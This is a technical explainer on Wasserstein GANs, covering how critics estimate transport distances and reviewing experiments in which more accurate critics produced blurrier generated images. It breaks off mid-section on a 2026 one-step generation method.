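# Why a more accurate critic can hurt the generator: distance estimates and sample quality in adversarial training

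## What a critic estimates, and why accuracy was expected to help

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a method for training a neural network, the generator, to produce samples, usually images, that resemble a collection of real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into a sample. A second network scores samples, and the generator learns from how those scores respond to changes in its output. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and called the scoring network the discriminator. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed a variant in which the scoring network, renamed the critic, has a different task. Its scores are used to estimate how far the generator's output as a whole is from the real data, and training adjusts the generator to reduce that estimate.

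*How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) found that the method with the most accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance did not produce the best images. This contradicts the earlier expectation that a better estimate would make a better generator. The explanation depends on exactly what a critic estimates and which part of its work reaches the generator.

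### The game and the training loop

In the original GAN the discriminator outputs a probability $D(x)$ that a sample $x$ is real. With $z$ for the noise and $G(z)$ for the generated sample, the two networks play the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real samples in the first term and over noise in the second. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the discriminator to police and the generator to a team of counterfeiters. They proved that if both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generated samples have the same distribution as the data and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

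In practice the two networks take turns. The training program picks a small batch of real samples and a batch of noise vectors, runs the noise through the generator, and moves the discriminator's weights one small step in the direction that raises the sum. After $k$ such steps, it holds the discriminator fixed and updates the generator once. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$ in their experiments. They gave two reasons for not training the discriminator to completion between generator steps. It would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit, fitting the particular training samples rather than the distribution they came from. So the discriminator is close to its optimum at best, and only while the generator changes slowly.

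With a perfect discriminator, the value of this game equals, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The link is looser for the discriminators used in practice. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation problems in machine learning, lists among the method's limitations that the ideal analysis does not hold for finite networks and finite samples, and that the discriminator's loss may correlate poorly with how good the images look.

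### Two definitions of one distance

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Write $P_r$ for the distribution of real data and $P_g$ for that of the generator. Then

$$W_1(P_r, P_g) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|,$$

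where $\gamma$ ranges over all transport plans, that is, all ways of pairing real mass with generated mass so that nothing is left over on either side. This is the primal form. The distance $\|x-y\|$ between two single samples is the ground metric. For images it is ordinarily the Euclidean distance between their pixel values.

Suppose two real points lie on a line at 0 and 1, and two generated points lie at 2 and 3. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 moves each point by 2. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 moves one point by 3 and the other by 1, which also averages 2. Splitting the mass between the two pairings gives the same average, so the distance is 2.

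For images nobody can search through all the transport plans between two full distributions. A theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, offers another route to the same number:

$$W_1(P_r, P_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_g}[f(y)].$$

In this dual form, we look for a function $f$ that, on average, scores real data as high as possible and generated data as low as possible. The condition under the maximum, called the Lipschitz constraint, requires $f$ to be "1-Lipschitz", meaning that its score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between inputs.

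The function $f(x) = -x$ falls by exactly one unit per unit of distance. On the four points, its mean is $-0.5$ for the real points and $-2.5$ for the generated points, so the difference is 2, the same as before. No permitted function gives a larger difference, because $f(x) - f(y)$ is at most $|x-y|$ for any pair, and averaging over a transport plan shows that the difference of means can never exceed the cost of that plan. Without the constraint, $f(x) = -10x$ would give a difference of 20, and ever steeper functions would increase it without limit.

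In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic network is $f$. Training increases the difference of means under an approximate version of the constraint, and the resulting difference is the critic's estimate of the distance.

### What reaches the generator

Let $g_\theta$ be the generator with weights $\theta$. When its turn comes the critic $f$ stays fixed, and the generator's loss, the number its training tries to lower, is

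$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(g_\theta(z))].$$

A training step needs only the gradient of this loss, the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change. The first term does not contain $\theta$ and drops out. The chain rule, applied to the second term, gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[\,J_\theta(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g_\theta(z)}\right],$$

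where $J_\theta(z)$ is the matrix that describes how the generated sample shifts when the weights shift. The critic enters this formula in one place, as $\nabla_x f$, the slope of its score at the generated samples. The value of the loss appears nowhere. Neither do the critic's scores on real data, although real data shapes the critic during the critic's own steps. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, pointed out that one can delete the real-data term from the generator's loss altogether without changing which weights minimise it. The remaining number would then no longer approximate a distance at all.

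The four points on the line show that a critic can misjudge the distance and still have the right slope, or get the distance right with a slope of zero. The critic $f(x) = -x$ gives the correct distance, 2, and has slope $-1$ at both generated points, so the generator's step moves them left, towards the data. The critic $f(x) = -\max(x, 1.5)$ is flat up to 1.5 and falls after that. It satisfies the Lipschitz constraint, but it scores both real points at $-1.5$, so its estimate is 1, half the true distance. Its slope at 2 and 3 is still $-1$, so the generator receives exactly the same step as from the correct critic. A staircase critic that passes through the right heights at all four points, with a flat tread around each, estimates the distance as exactly 2. But its slope at the generated points is zero, so it gives the generator no step. The staircase violates the constraint between treads,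 where it drops too steeply, though critics in practice satisfy the constraint only roughly.

When does the critic's slope give the true gradient of the distance? Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it does if $f$ is an optimal critic, one that attains the maximum in the dual form:

$$\nabla_\theta W_1(P_r, P_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\nabla_\theta f(g_\theta(z))],$$

where $P_\theta$ is the generator's distribution at weights $\theta$, and provided both sides exist. The proof has to deal with an awkward fact. The optimal critic itself depends on $\theta$, since a different generator calls for a different critic, and the training step ignores this dependence. An "envelope theorem" from economics settles the matter. At a maximum, a small change in $f$ has no first-order effect on the value, so holding $f$ fixed costs nothing. For a critic short of the maximum the theorem gives no guarantee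 in either direction.

Freezing the critic matters for other GAN losses as well. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) considers one real point at 0 and one generated point elsewhere. The loss under the optimal discriminator is the same wherever the generated point lies, but the gradient can still be non-zero when the discriminator is frozen for the generator's step. When it is, gradient descent can move the point, even though the constant loss alone would suggest that it cannot.

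*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) derives the gradient of the optimal critic between paired samples. Suppose the best transport plan pairs a generated sample with a particular real one. Wherever the optimal critic is differentiable along the straight line between them, its gradient points to the real sample and has length 1. This is the transport gradient. It gives the generated sample a direction to move in but not a distance, because its length is 1 however far away the real sample is.

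### The original argument for a well-trained critic

Arjovsky and colleagues began with distributions that do not overlap. In their example, the real data is spread evenly along a vertical segment, and the generated data along an identical parallel segment a distance $|\theta|$ to the side. The Wasserstein-1 distance between them is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other and has a usable slope all the way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every nonzero $\theta$ and drops to zero only when the segments coincide, so it shows that the distributions differ but not which way to move the generated one.

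The example matters for images because realistic pictures probably occupy only a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The surface for the data and the surface for an imperfect generator are unlikely to overlap more than negligibly. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for an ordinary feedforward generator, the Wasserstein-1 distance varies continuously with the weights and has a gradient almost everywhere, and that neither property holds in general for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

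*Wasserstein GAN* draws a practical rule from this: "we can (and should) train the critic till optimality". In the original GAN, a discriminator that became too good left the generator with vanishing gradients, a problem analysed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017). With the Wasserstein-1 distance, more training should only make the critic's gradient more reliable. *Wasserstein GAN* demonstrates the difference with a discriminator and a critic, each trained to the optimum on two separate bell curves. The discriminator saturated, with flat stretches over the samples, while the critic settled into a nearly straight slope. The paper argues that the generator and critic therefore no longer have to be balanced in strength: "The better the critic, the higher quality the gradients".

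Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou also argued that a critic kept at its optimum would prevent mode collapse, the failure in which a generator produces a few kinds of image over and over. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its output on the highest-scoring points. It can't rely on this strategy if the critic returns to the optimum after every generator step. In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), the conference version of their work, a generator trained on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle learned the circle first and then the separate clusters, without dropping any.

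Their algorithm enforces the Lipschitz constraint by weight clipping. After each critic step, every weight $w$ of the critic goes back into a small interval:

$$w \leftarrow \min(\max(w, -c),\, c), \qquad c = 0.01.$$

Bounding the weights bounds the critic's slope, but the bound is an unknown number $K$ that depends on the network's architecture. At best, such a critic therefore estimates $K$ times the distance. Training used five critic steps for each generator step and batches of 64 images. This is more critic training than in the original GAN, but it is far from proof that the critic reached the optimum the theory assumes.

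The last reason to expect accuracy to help was that the critic's loss follows sample quality. Arjovsky and colleagues trained on 64 by 64 pixel photographs of bedrooms and plotted the critic's estimate next to sample images. The estimate fell quickly as the images improved with a convolutional generator, and both changed more slowly with a plain four-layer generator. In a third run, the learning rates were so high that training failed, and neither the estimate nor the images changed. The corresponding curves for the original GAN stayed flat or rose even while its images improved. The critic's estimate made training much more convenient, since people had previously had to keep looking at samples to tell whether the model was making progress.

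The curves are weak evidence, though, that the critic measures the distance accurately. They were compared with image quality by eye, and in a single successful run almost any quantity that declines over time will track the improvement in the images. The failed run helps a little, since neither the curve nor the image quality changed. *Wasserstein GAN* does not offer the loss as a way of ranking models, because the unknown factor $K$ differs between critics and because a critic of finite size makes it "hard to know just how close" the estimate is to the true distance.

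Teaching materials tend to omit such reservations. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), a tutorial, describes the critic as a helper for estimating the Wasserstein distance, and explains that as the loss falls, the distance shrinks and the generator's output gets closer to the real data.

### From weight clipping to the gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. If the clipping interval is wide, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and if it is narrow, the gradients can vanish in a deep network. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) raises a more basic objection. An optimal critic uses the full slope that the constraint allows, but in deep networks with the common rectified linear units, only an extremely limited set of clipped functions reach the maximum slope of their class. In almost all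 cases, therefore, a clipped network cannot represent the optimal critic.

Gulrajani and colleagues saw the effect on toy data. Clipped critics, trained to their optimum against a fixed generator, learned very simple functions and missed the finer structure of the distribution. Their remedy leaves the weights alone and adds a gradient penalty to the loss that the critic's training minimises:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}[f(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\!\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\right], \qquad \hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}.$$

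Here $x$ is a real sample, $\tilde{x}$ is a generated one, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between them. The weight $\lambda$ was 10 in all the paper's experiments. The first two terms are the negative of the critic's estimate. The third pushes the length of the critic's gradient towards 1, because the optimal critic's gradient has length 1 along the lines of transport. The penalty matches this condition imperfectly, since the theorem concerns lines between samples paired by the best transport plan, whereas the penalty uses lines between samples that share a position in a batch. The penalty also discourages other gradient lengths without ruling them out.

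On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the penalty gave faster training and better image scores than clipping, even with the same optimiser. This fitted the expectation that a critic closer to the theory's requirements would lead to better pictures. But Gulrajani and colleagues did not compare either critic's estimate with a known distance, so the gain may have come from more accurate estimates or from better-behaved gradients. They did connect accuracy with sample quality in another experiment, where they trained large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits and the critic's loss on the training images drifted away from its loss on held-out images. They took this to mean that the critic had overfitted and was estimating the distance inaccurately, at which point, they wrote, "all bets are off" about its correlation with sample quality.

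### Which distance, and which quality

So far "the distance" has meant the distributional distance, which is between the full data distribution and the generator's full distribution. The 2017 theorems are about this distance. But training uses only batches. The batch distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance between a small sample of real data and a small sample of generated data, and it is a different quantity. Stanczuk and colleagues made this distinction central to their analysis.

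A coin flip shows the difference between the distributional distance and the batch distance. If the real data and the generator's output are both 0 or 1 with equal probability, the generator is perfect and the distributional distance is zero. With batches of one sample each, the two samples agree half the time and differ by 1 the other half, so the batch distance is one half on average. With batches of two, the average is three eighths. It keeps falling as batches grow, but it is positive at every finite batch size.

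A critic can be accurate in two senses. Stanczuk and colleagues define an oracle estimator, which takes the critic that is optimal for the full distributions and averages its scores over a batch, and a mini-batch estimator, which finds the best critic for that batch alone. In the coin example, a constant function is optimal for the full distributions, so the oracle estimator correctly gives zero on every batch. With one sample from each distribution, the mini-batch estimator gives 1 whenever the samples differ, which is the correct distance between the samples but not between the distributions. A critic in actual training matches neither definition, because its weights carry over from batch to batch and each batch changes them only slightly.

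The critic's reported value, the difference of mean scores plotted on a training curve, may differ from both distances. Mallasto and colleagues list three sources of error: the network can represent only some functions and obeys the constraint only approximately, the averages come from finite samples, and the optimisation may stop before reaching the best critic. Weight clipping also introduces an unknown scale $K$. None of these errors translates directly into an error in the gradient at the generated samples, as the truncated critic on the line showed.

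People want a generator to produce images that look real and cover the variety of the data, which is different from the distance a critic estimates. Human judgement is slow and depends on how the task is set up, so most experiments on critic accuracy and sample quality use one of two automatic scores, both built on the image classifier Inception.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). They compute it as $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)))$, where $p(y|x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the images together cover many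 classes. Salimans and colleagues found that it agreed well with human ratings, but warned that training a generator directly to raise it would produce adversarial examples, images that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

The Inception Score makes no use of real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, therefore proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares the classifier's internal features on real and generated images through their means $m_r, m_g$ and covariances $C_r, C_g$:

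$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower scores are better. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images for each measurement. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a kind of transport distance, between two normal distributions with those means and covariances.

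## Experiments that train the same generator with a better distance estimate

In 2019, Mallasto and colleagues tested whether accuracy helps by training the same generator with a more accurate critic and comparing the images. They based this critic on a second version of the dual problem, which needs neither weight clipping nor a gradient penalty.

### The c-transform critic

The dual form used so far has one function $f$, which scores real and generated samples alike. The general form has two, $\varphi$ for real samples and $\psi$ for generated ones:

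$$W_1(P_r, P_g) = \max_{\varphi,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\varphi(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\psi(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x) + \psi(y) \le \|x-y\| \;\text{ for every } x, y.$$

For a given $\varphi$, the best $\psi$ is easy to find. At each generated sample $y$ it should be as large as the constraints allow, and the tightest constraint gives

$$\varphi^c(y) = \min_x \{\|x-y\| - \varphi(x)\}.$$

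This is the c-transform of $\varphi$, named after the cost $c$ of moving $x$ to $y$. $\varphi$ can be any function, however steep, because the formula defines the second function so that the pair satisfies the constraint. If $\varphi$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $\varphi^c = -\varphi$, which gives the ordinary Wasserstein GAN formula.

The minimum over all possible images can't be computed, so in practice it is taken over a batch of $N$ real images $x_j$ and $N$ generated images $y_i$. The critic network scores each real image, and the program fills a matrix with the entries $A_{ij} = \|x_j - y_i\| - \varphi(x_j)$, one row for each generated image. The estimate is the mean of the row minima plus the mean of the scores $\varphi(x_j)$, and the critic is trained to increase it. Mallasto had already used this computation in *(q,p)-Wasserstein GANs* (2019), but took the minimum over the real and generated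 samples together and added penalty terms. The later comparison dropped the penalties as unnecessary.

In the example of four points on a line, the real points are 0 and 1, the generated points are 2 and 3, and the distance is 2. With $\varphi(x) = -x$, the row for the point at 2 contains 2 and 2, and the row for the point at 3 contains 3 and 3. The row minima average 2.5 and the scores of the real points average $-0.5$, so the estimate is 2, the correct distance. The steep function $\varphi(x) = -10x$, which gave a false distance of 20 in the unconstrained ordinary form, now gives $2.5 - 5 = -2.5$. Excessive steepness lowers the estimate, so training doesn't favor it. No critic can overestimate the batch distance this way, because the two scores of any pair in the batch add up to at most the distance between them, and averaging over the best transport plan extends this bound to the whole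 estimate.

A constant critic gives 1.5 on the same points, which is the average distance from each generated point to the nearest real one. The c-transform therefore recovers a fair share of the true distance before the critic learns anything, because its formula already includes the distances between samples.

The entropic version replaces the hard minimum of each row of the matrix $A$ with a smooth one:

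$$\varphi^{c}_{\epsilon}(y_i) = -\epsilon \,\log \frac{e^{-A_{i1}/\epsilon} + e^{-A_{i2}/\epsilon} + \dots + e^{-A_{iN}/\epsilon}}{N}.$$

When the smoothing level $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the smallest entry in the row dominates and the formula gives the ordinary c-transform. When $\epsilon$ is very large, the formula approaches the plain average of the row. Smoothing penalizes transport plans that match each sample to only one partner, so the best plan spreads a sample's mass over several. The smoothed cost is not zero even between two identical distributions. Subtracting half the smoothed cost of transporting each distribution to itself corrects this and gives the Sinkhorn divergence.

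### How accurate the critics were

For the estimation test, Mallasto and colleagues used three image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), and split each into two halves. They trained each critic on 500 pairs of batches, with 64 images from each half. Then they froze the critic, used it to estimate the distance between the batches in 100 further pairs, and compared its estimates with those from a standard transport solver. They repeated the procedure 20 times with fresh networks. They tested two kinds of critic, a simple network with two hidden layers and the convolutional critic of DCGAN, a widely used image GAN.

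| Critic | MNIST, simple network | CIFAR-10, simple network | CelebA, simple network | CelebA, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 14.98 | 27.26 | 48.65 | 48.72 |
| Gradient penalty | 14.89 | 27.14 | 48.00 | 96.19 |
| c-transform | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.84 | 2.11 |
| Entropic, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.43 | 1.29 | 2.52 | 1.74 |
| Entropic, $\epsilon = 1$ | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

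The numbers are average errors that count only shortfalls, so an estimate above the solver's value has zero error. For the entropic critics, the solver's value is the Sinkhorn divergence, not the Wasserstein-1 distance. These critics often exceeded it, which is why some of their errors are almost zero. The 0.04 therefore does not mean that the entropic critic came seventy times closer to the Wasserstein-1 distance than the c-transform did.

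The gap between the c-transform and the two standard critics is much too large for such details to explain. On CelebA the distance between two batches of 64 is roughly 50, so a shortfall of 48 means that the clipped and penalised critics' estimates were close to zero. The convolutional critic with the penalty had an average shortfall of 96, which is possible only if many of its estimates were negative, and its results varied enormously between runs.

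However, an estimate near zero may be less of a failure than the table suggests, because both halves came from the same collection. Unless the split separated different kinds of image, the halves are samples from one distribution, and the distributional distance is zero. A critic that learned only what holds for new images would not distinguish them. The c-transform gets close to 50 because it compares the two batches pixel by pixel. The test shows convincingly that the c-transform estimates the batch distance accurately, but it can't show which critic better estimates the distributional distance.

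A second test by the same group addresses that question more directly. They took two fixed sets of 512 images from each collection and again trained for 500 steps. On CelebA the exact distance between the full sets was 43.07. A c-transform critic trained on all the images at once estimated it at 43.06. The estimate was 28.17 with the gradient penalty and 20.93 with weight clipping. When the critics trained on batches of 64 instead, the gradient penalty's estimate for the full sets fell to 10.10, while the c-transform's was 41.80. The c-transform's estimate also depended on the batch size at evaluation, rising to 46.83 on batches of 64, because it uses the best partner within each batch and a smaller batch contains fewer good partners. The ordinary estimate is a difference between averages of fixed scores, so splitting the same images into smaller batches leaves its mean unchanged.

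In a longer run on CIFAR-10 images, the c-transform critics converged quickly, whereas the clipped and penalised critics had not fully converged after 15,000 steps. A test that stops at 500 steps therefore measures speed as much as final accuracy, which favours the c-transform critics. But speed also matters in actual GAN training, because the critic gets only a few steps before the generator changes again.

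### What the generators produced

For the generation test, Mallasto and colleagues trained a DCGAN generator on CelebA with each kind of critic. Every run lasted 50,000 generator steps, with five critic steps before each. At every generator step they also computed the exact distance between the current batches to see how well each critic estimated it as the generator changed.

The c-transform and entropic critics again followed the batch distance much more closely than the other critics did, but their generators produced blurry faces that "look like averages of clusters of faces". The gradient penalty gave the best images, although its estimates were far too high this time. Mallasto and colleagues attribute the overestimates to critics that broke the Lipschitz constraint.

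The generator trained with weight clipping had not converged to anything meaningful by the end. The clipped critic was about as inaccurate as the penalised one, so an inaccurate estimate is not enough to produce good images. Something else about the penalised critic must account for its success.

When the experiment was repeated with the simple network as critic, the penalised and clipped critics' estimates fluctuated even more than before, yet the exact distance between batches still fell steadily. The generator was improving even though these estimates were nearly useless, possibly because a critic's slope can be right when its value is wrong. With the c-transform critics, the exact distance made sudden jumps, apparently when the critic underestimated it.

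Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA at a higher resolution, with networks based on StyleGAN, a much stronger image generator. Again, the c-transform critic closely matched the batch distance but its generator made very blurry faces, while the gradient penalty gave realistic ones. The weaker DCGAN networks are therefore unlikely to have caused the blur. In the gradient penalty run, the loss did not fall as the faces improved, although Arjovsky and colleagues had presented a falling loss as one of the practical benefits of the Wasserstein GAN.

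Stanczuk and colleagues also tried the entropic critic with $\epsilon = 1000$. The faces did not become sharper, even though heavy smoothing brings the value on a batch much closer to the value for the full distributions. This suggests that the difference between the two values did not cause the blur. However, the run is only limited evidence about the effect of accuracy, because distances between face images are in the tens, and smoothing of 1,000 makes the Sinkhorn divergence very different from the Wasserstein-1 distance.

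### Replacing the critic with an exact computation

Stanczuk and colleagues ruled out the c-transform critic's training as the cause of the blur by removing the critic, which is a neural network, altogether. For each pair of batches, they computed the Sinkhorn divergence with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method for smoothed transport. Every step of the algorithm is differentiable, so the generator can learn directly from its result. This corresponds to a critic that reaches its optimum before every generator step, as Arjovsky and colleagues had recommended, except that the optimum is for the batch rather than the full distributions.

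The method came from earlier work by Kilian Fatras and others, who had used it successfully on a two-dimensional pattern of eight clusters. Stanczuk and colleagues ran it on CelebA at four smoothing levels (0.01, 1, 10 and 100), and the faces were blurry and lacked variety at all four. The runs at 0.01 and 1 are the informative ones because the divergence stays close to the Wasserstein-1 distance only at those levels.

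*On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models* (Pinetz, Soukup and Pock, 2019) compares two families of methods on CIFAR-10, using scores rather than visual judgements. "Full-batch" methods use a conventional algorithm to solve the transport problem between a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. The other family trains a neural critic, either with the gradient penalty or with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

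| Method | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn | 4.1 | not reported |
| Quadratic smoothing | 4.25 | not reported |
| Quadratic smoothing, re-centred | 4.61 | not reported |
| Sinkhorn, re-centred | 4.69 | not reported |
| Neural critic, gradient penalty | 6.68 | 40.1 |
| Neural critic, spectral normalisation | 6.80 | 40.9 |
| Neural critic, corrected spectral normalisation | 6.93 | 38.3 |

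The "re-centred" methods solve the problem several times, each time smoothing around the previous solution, which lets them smooth heavily with less distortion. The "corrected" normalisation properly computes the stretching factor for convolutional layers, which the usual shortcut can get wrong.

The neural critics scored about two points better, a large margin on this measure. But Pinetz and colleagues had the full-batch solvers compare images by features rather than pixels. The features came from a network trained adversarially alongside the generator, so these methods also included a learned adversary. The smoothing was heavy, at levels from 500 to 10,000, and the batches had only 200 images, so it is unclear how accurately the solvers estimated the Wasserstein distance between images. The penalty's scores also come from another group's paper, so the two families were not tested under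 identical conditions.

Batch size may explain much of this result. Pinetz and colleagues point out that a 2018 method by Tim Salimans and others reached state-of-the-art results with full-batch transport by using far more computing power than Pinetz's group had. They conclude that a full-batch method is preferable when batches can represent the whole problem, but that batches can't do this for most image benchmarks.

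### What else the swap changes

Neither Mallasto and colleagues nor Stanczuk and colleagues report an Inception Score or FID for their CelebA runs. Both groups judged the faces by eye. This is adequate for the main result, because a sharp face is easy to tell from an average of several. But visual inspection doesn't establish how large the difference is, or whether the generator trained with the penalty also covers the variety of the data.

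A more serious problem is that replacing the critic changes more than its accuracy. In these experiments the generator's loss changed as well. With the ordinary loss, the direction in which a generated image should move comes from the slope of the critic network at that image. Under the c-transform, the only part of the loss that depends on a generated image $y_i$ is its own row minimum. If real image $x_{j^*}$ attains that minimum, then

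$$\nabla_{y_i}\left(\|x_{j^*}-y_i\| - \varphi(x_{j^*})\right) = \frac{y_i - x_{j^*}}{\|y_i - x_{j^*}\|}.$$

A step against this gradient moves the generated image in a straight line through pixel space towards one real image in the batch. The critic's scores help determine which real image that is, but the critic's slope no longer appears in the gradient. The next batch has different real images to match, so the generator is pulled towards many faces in turn and may well end up producing an average of them.

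In their generation runs, Mallasto and colleagues applied the network to the generated images and took the minimum for each real one. They report similar results with the roles reversed. Whenever each generated image is the best partner of exactly one real image, the critic's scores cancel out of the loss and leave only the average pixel distance between partners, which may explain the similarity. This also fits the finding by Stanczuk and colleagues that methods approximating the batch distance accurately performed about the same with fully connected and convolutional networks. A convolutional critic normally brings in a lot of information about how images are structured, but that information can't help much if the critic's slope never reaches the generator.

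The blurry faces are therefore evidence against minimising the batch distance between pixels, but they do not show that an accurate critic harms a generator that keeps its ordinary loss.

### Accurate critics with the ordinary generator loss

Two groups have trained critics for accuracy without changing the generator's loss. The earlier study, *A Two-Step Computation of the Exact GAN Wasserstein Distance* (Liu, Gu and Samaras, 2018), divides the critic's work into two steps. First, a linear program finds the best possible score for each real and generated image in a batch, which gives the exact batch distance. These scores are only a list of numbers, with no slope for a generator to follow, so the second step uses five training updates to move the critic network's scores towards them. If the network's scores still violate the constraint, the method scales down the network's weights. The generator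 then follows the network's slope in the usual way.

Liu and colleagues checked the accuracy of the distance estimates on a two-dimensional toy problem with one cluster of generated points and eight clusters of real ones. The exact distance was 8.74 with the Euclidean ground metric and 10.87 with the $\ell_1$ metric, which adds up the differences along each coordinate. The two-step critic's estimates were very close to both values. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation gave about 4.6, and the gradient penalty's estimate was unstable and far from either value. Yet they plotted the gradient-penalty critic's scores over the plane and found that the slopes of those scores gave the generator good directions.

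On CIFAR-10 the two-step method, with the $\ell_1$ metric, had an Inception Score of 3.13, compared with 2.99 for the gradient penalty, 2.96 for spectral normalisation and 2.77 for weight clipping. The reported spreads are between 0.15 and 0.22, so the lead over the penalty is within the noise. On MNIST the two-step method and the penalty nearly tied, at 2.35 and 2.34. All the scores are very low. The penalty reached 6.68 in the comparison by Pinetz and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues attribute their own low scores to shallow networks and enlarged images. With scores this low, the experiment shows little more than that the more exact method did no visible harm. Liu and colleagues also did not measure the critic's accuracy on images, and five steps per batch may leave the network well short of the exact critic scores.

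Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, went further in separating the two changes. They use the c-transform to train the critic and keep it away from the generator. For each batch their method computes three quantities:

$$J_1 = \overline{\varphi(x)} - \overline{\varphi(y)}, \qquad J_2 = \overline{\varphi(x)} + \overline{\varphi^c(y)}, \qquad J_3 = \overline{(-\varphi)^c(x)} - \overline{\varphi(y)},$$

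where the bars are averages over the batch. $J_1$ is the ordinary estimate. $J_2$ applies the c-transform on the generated side, and $J_3$ does so on the real side. If the critic satisfies the constraint between all real and generated samples, $J_1$ can't exceed either of the others. A batch in which it does exceed one of them has exposed a violation. The critic's next step then raises $J_2$ or $J_3$, whichever fell short, and this pushes down the offending difference in scores. If there is no violation, the step raises $J_1$. The generator always trains on $J_1$.

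Kwon and colleagues showed that the resulting critics are accurate on fixed data. On two-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, the method learned a nearly correct critic even from batches of eight. They also used it to estimate the distance between the full sets of 5,000 images of the digit 1 and 5,000 images of the digit 2, rather than between single batches. Its estimate converged to the exact value, while the estimates from the methods they compared it with did not.

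When they used the method to train generators on MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images and CIFAR-10, the generated images looked about as good as those from the gradient penalty, and training was about six times faster. The images did not have the blur seen in the earlier c-transform experiments. They report FID only as curves during training, so the comparison again rests largely on visual judgement. During these runs they tracked the critic's steepest slope between samples, which stayed close to 1 as it should, but they did not measure the critic's error against an exact distance.

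Kwon and colleagues attribute the difference to how the objectives average over batches. $J_1$ is linear in the batch, so averaging it over many batches gives the same value as computing it on the full distributions. A critic trained on $J_1$ over thousands of batches therefore learns about the distance between those distributions. $J_2$ and $J_3$ contain a minimum over the batch, and averaging that minimum over many batches does not give the minimum over the full distributions. A generator trained on them therefore minimises something other than the distance between the distributions. They prove that in the simplest case, with numbers on a line and batches of one, the generator's best strategy is to output the median every time.

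The evidence from these two studies is more limited than the evidence for the blur, and greater accuracy did not clearly improve the images in either study. But they show that a critic can be more accurate without making the generator's output blurry.

### Exact batch transport in 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the critic swap and scored it with FID. The closest recent work drops the critic and trains on batch transport directly, and its results are hard to reconcile with the blurry faces. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced W-Flow, which trains generators that produce an image in a single pass. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29 at 256 by 256 pixels, a record for such generators.

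W-Flow computes two smoothed transport plans at each step, one from the generated batch to a real batch and one from the generated batch to other generated samples. For a generated sample $x$, the first plan gives an average $T_{q,p}(x)$ of the real samples it should move towards. The second gives a similar average $T_{q,q}(x)$ of generated samples. The sample's direction is the difference,

$$V(x) = T_{q,p}(x) - T_{q,q}(x),$$

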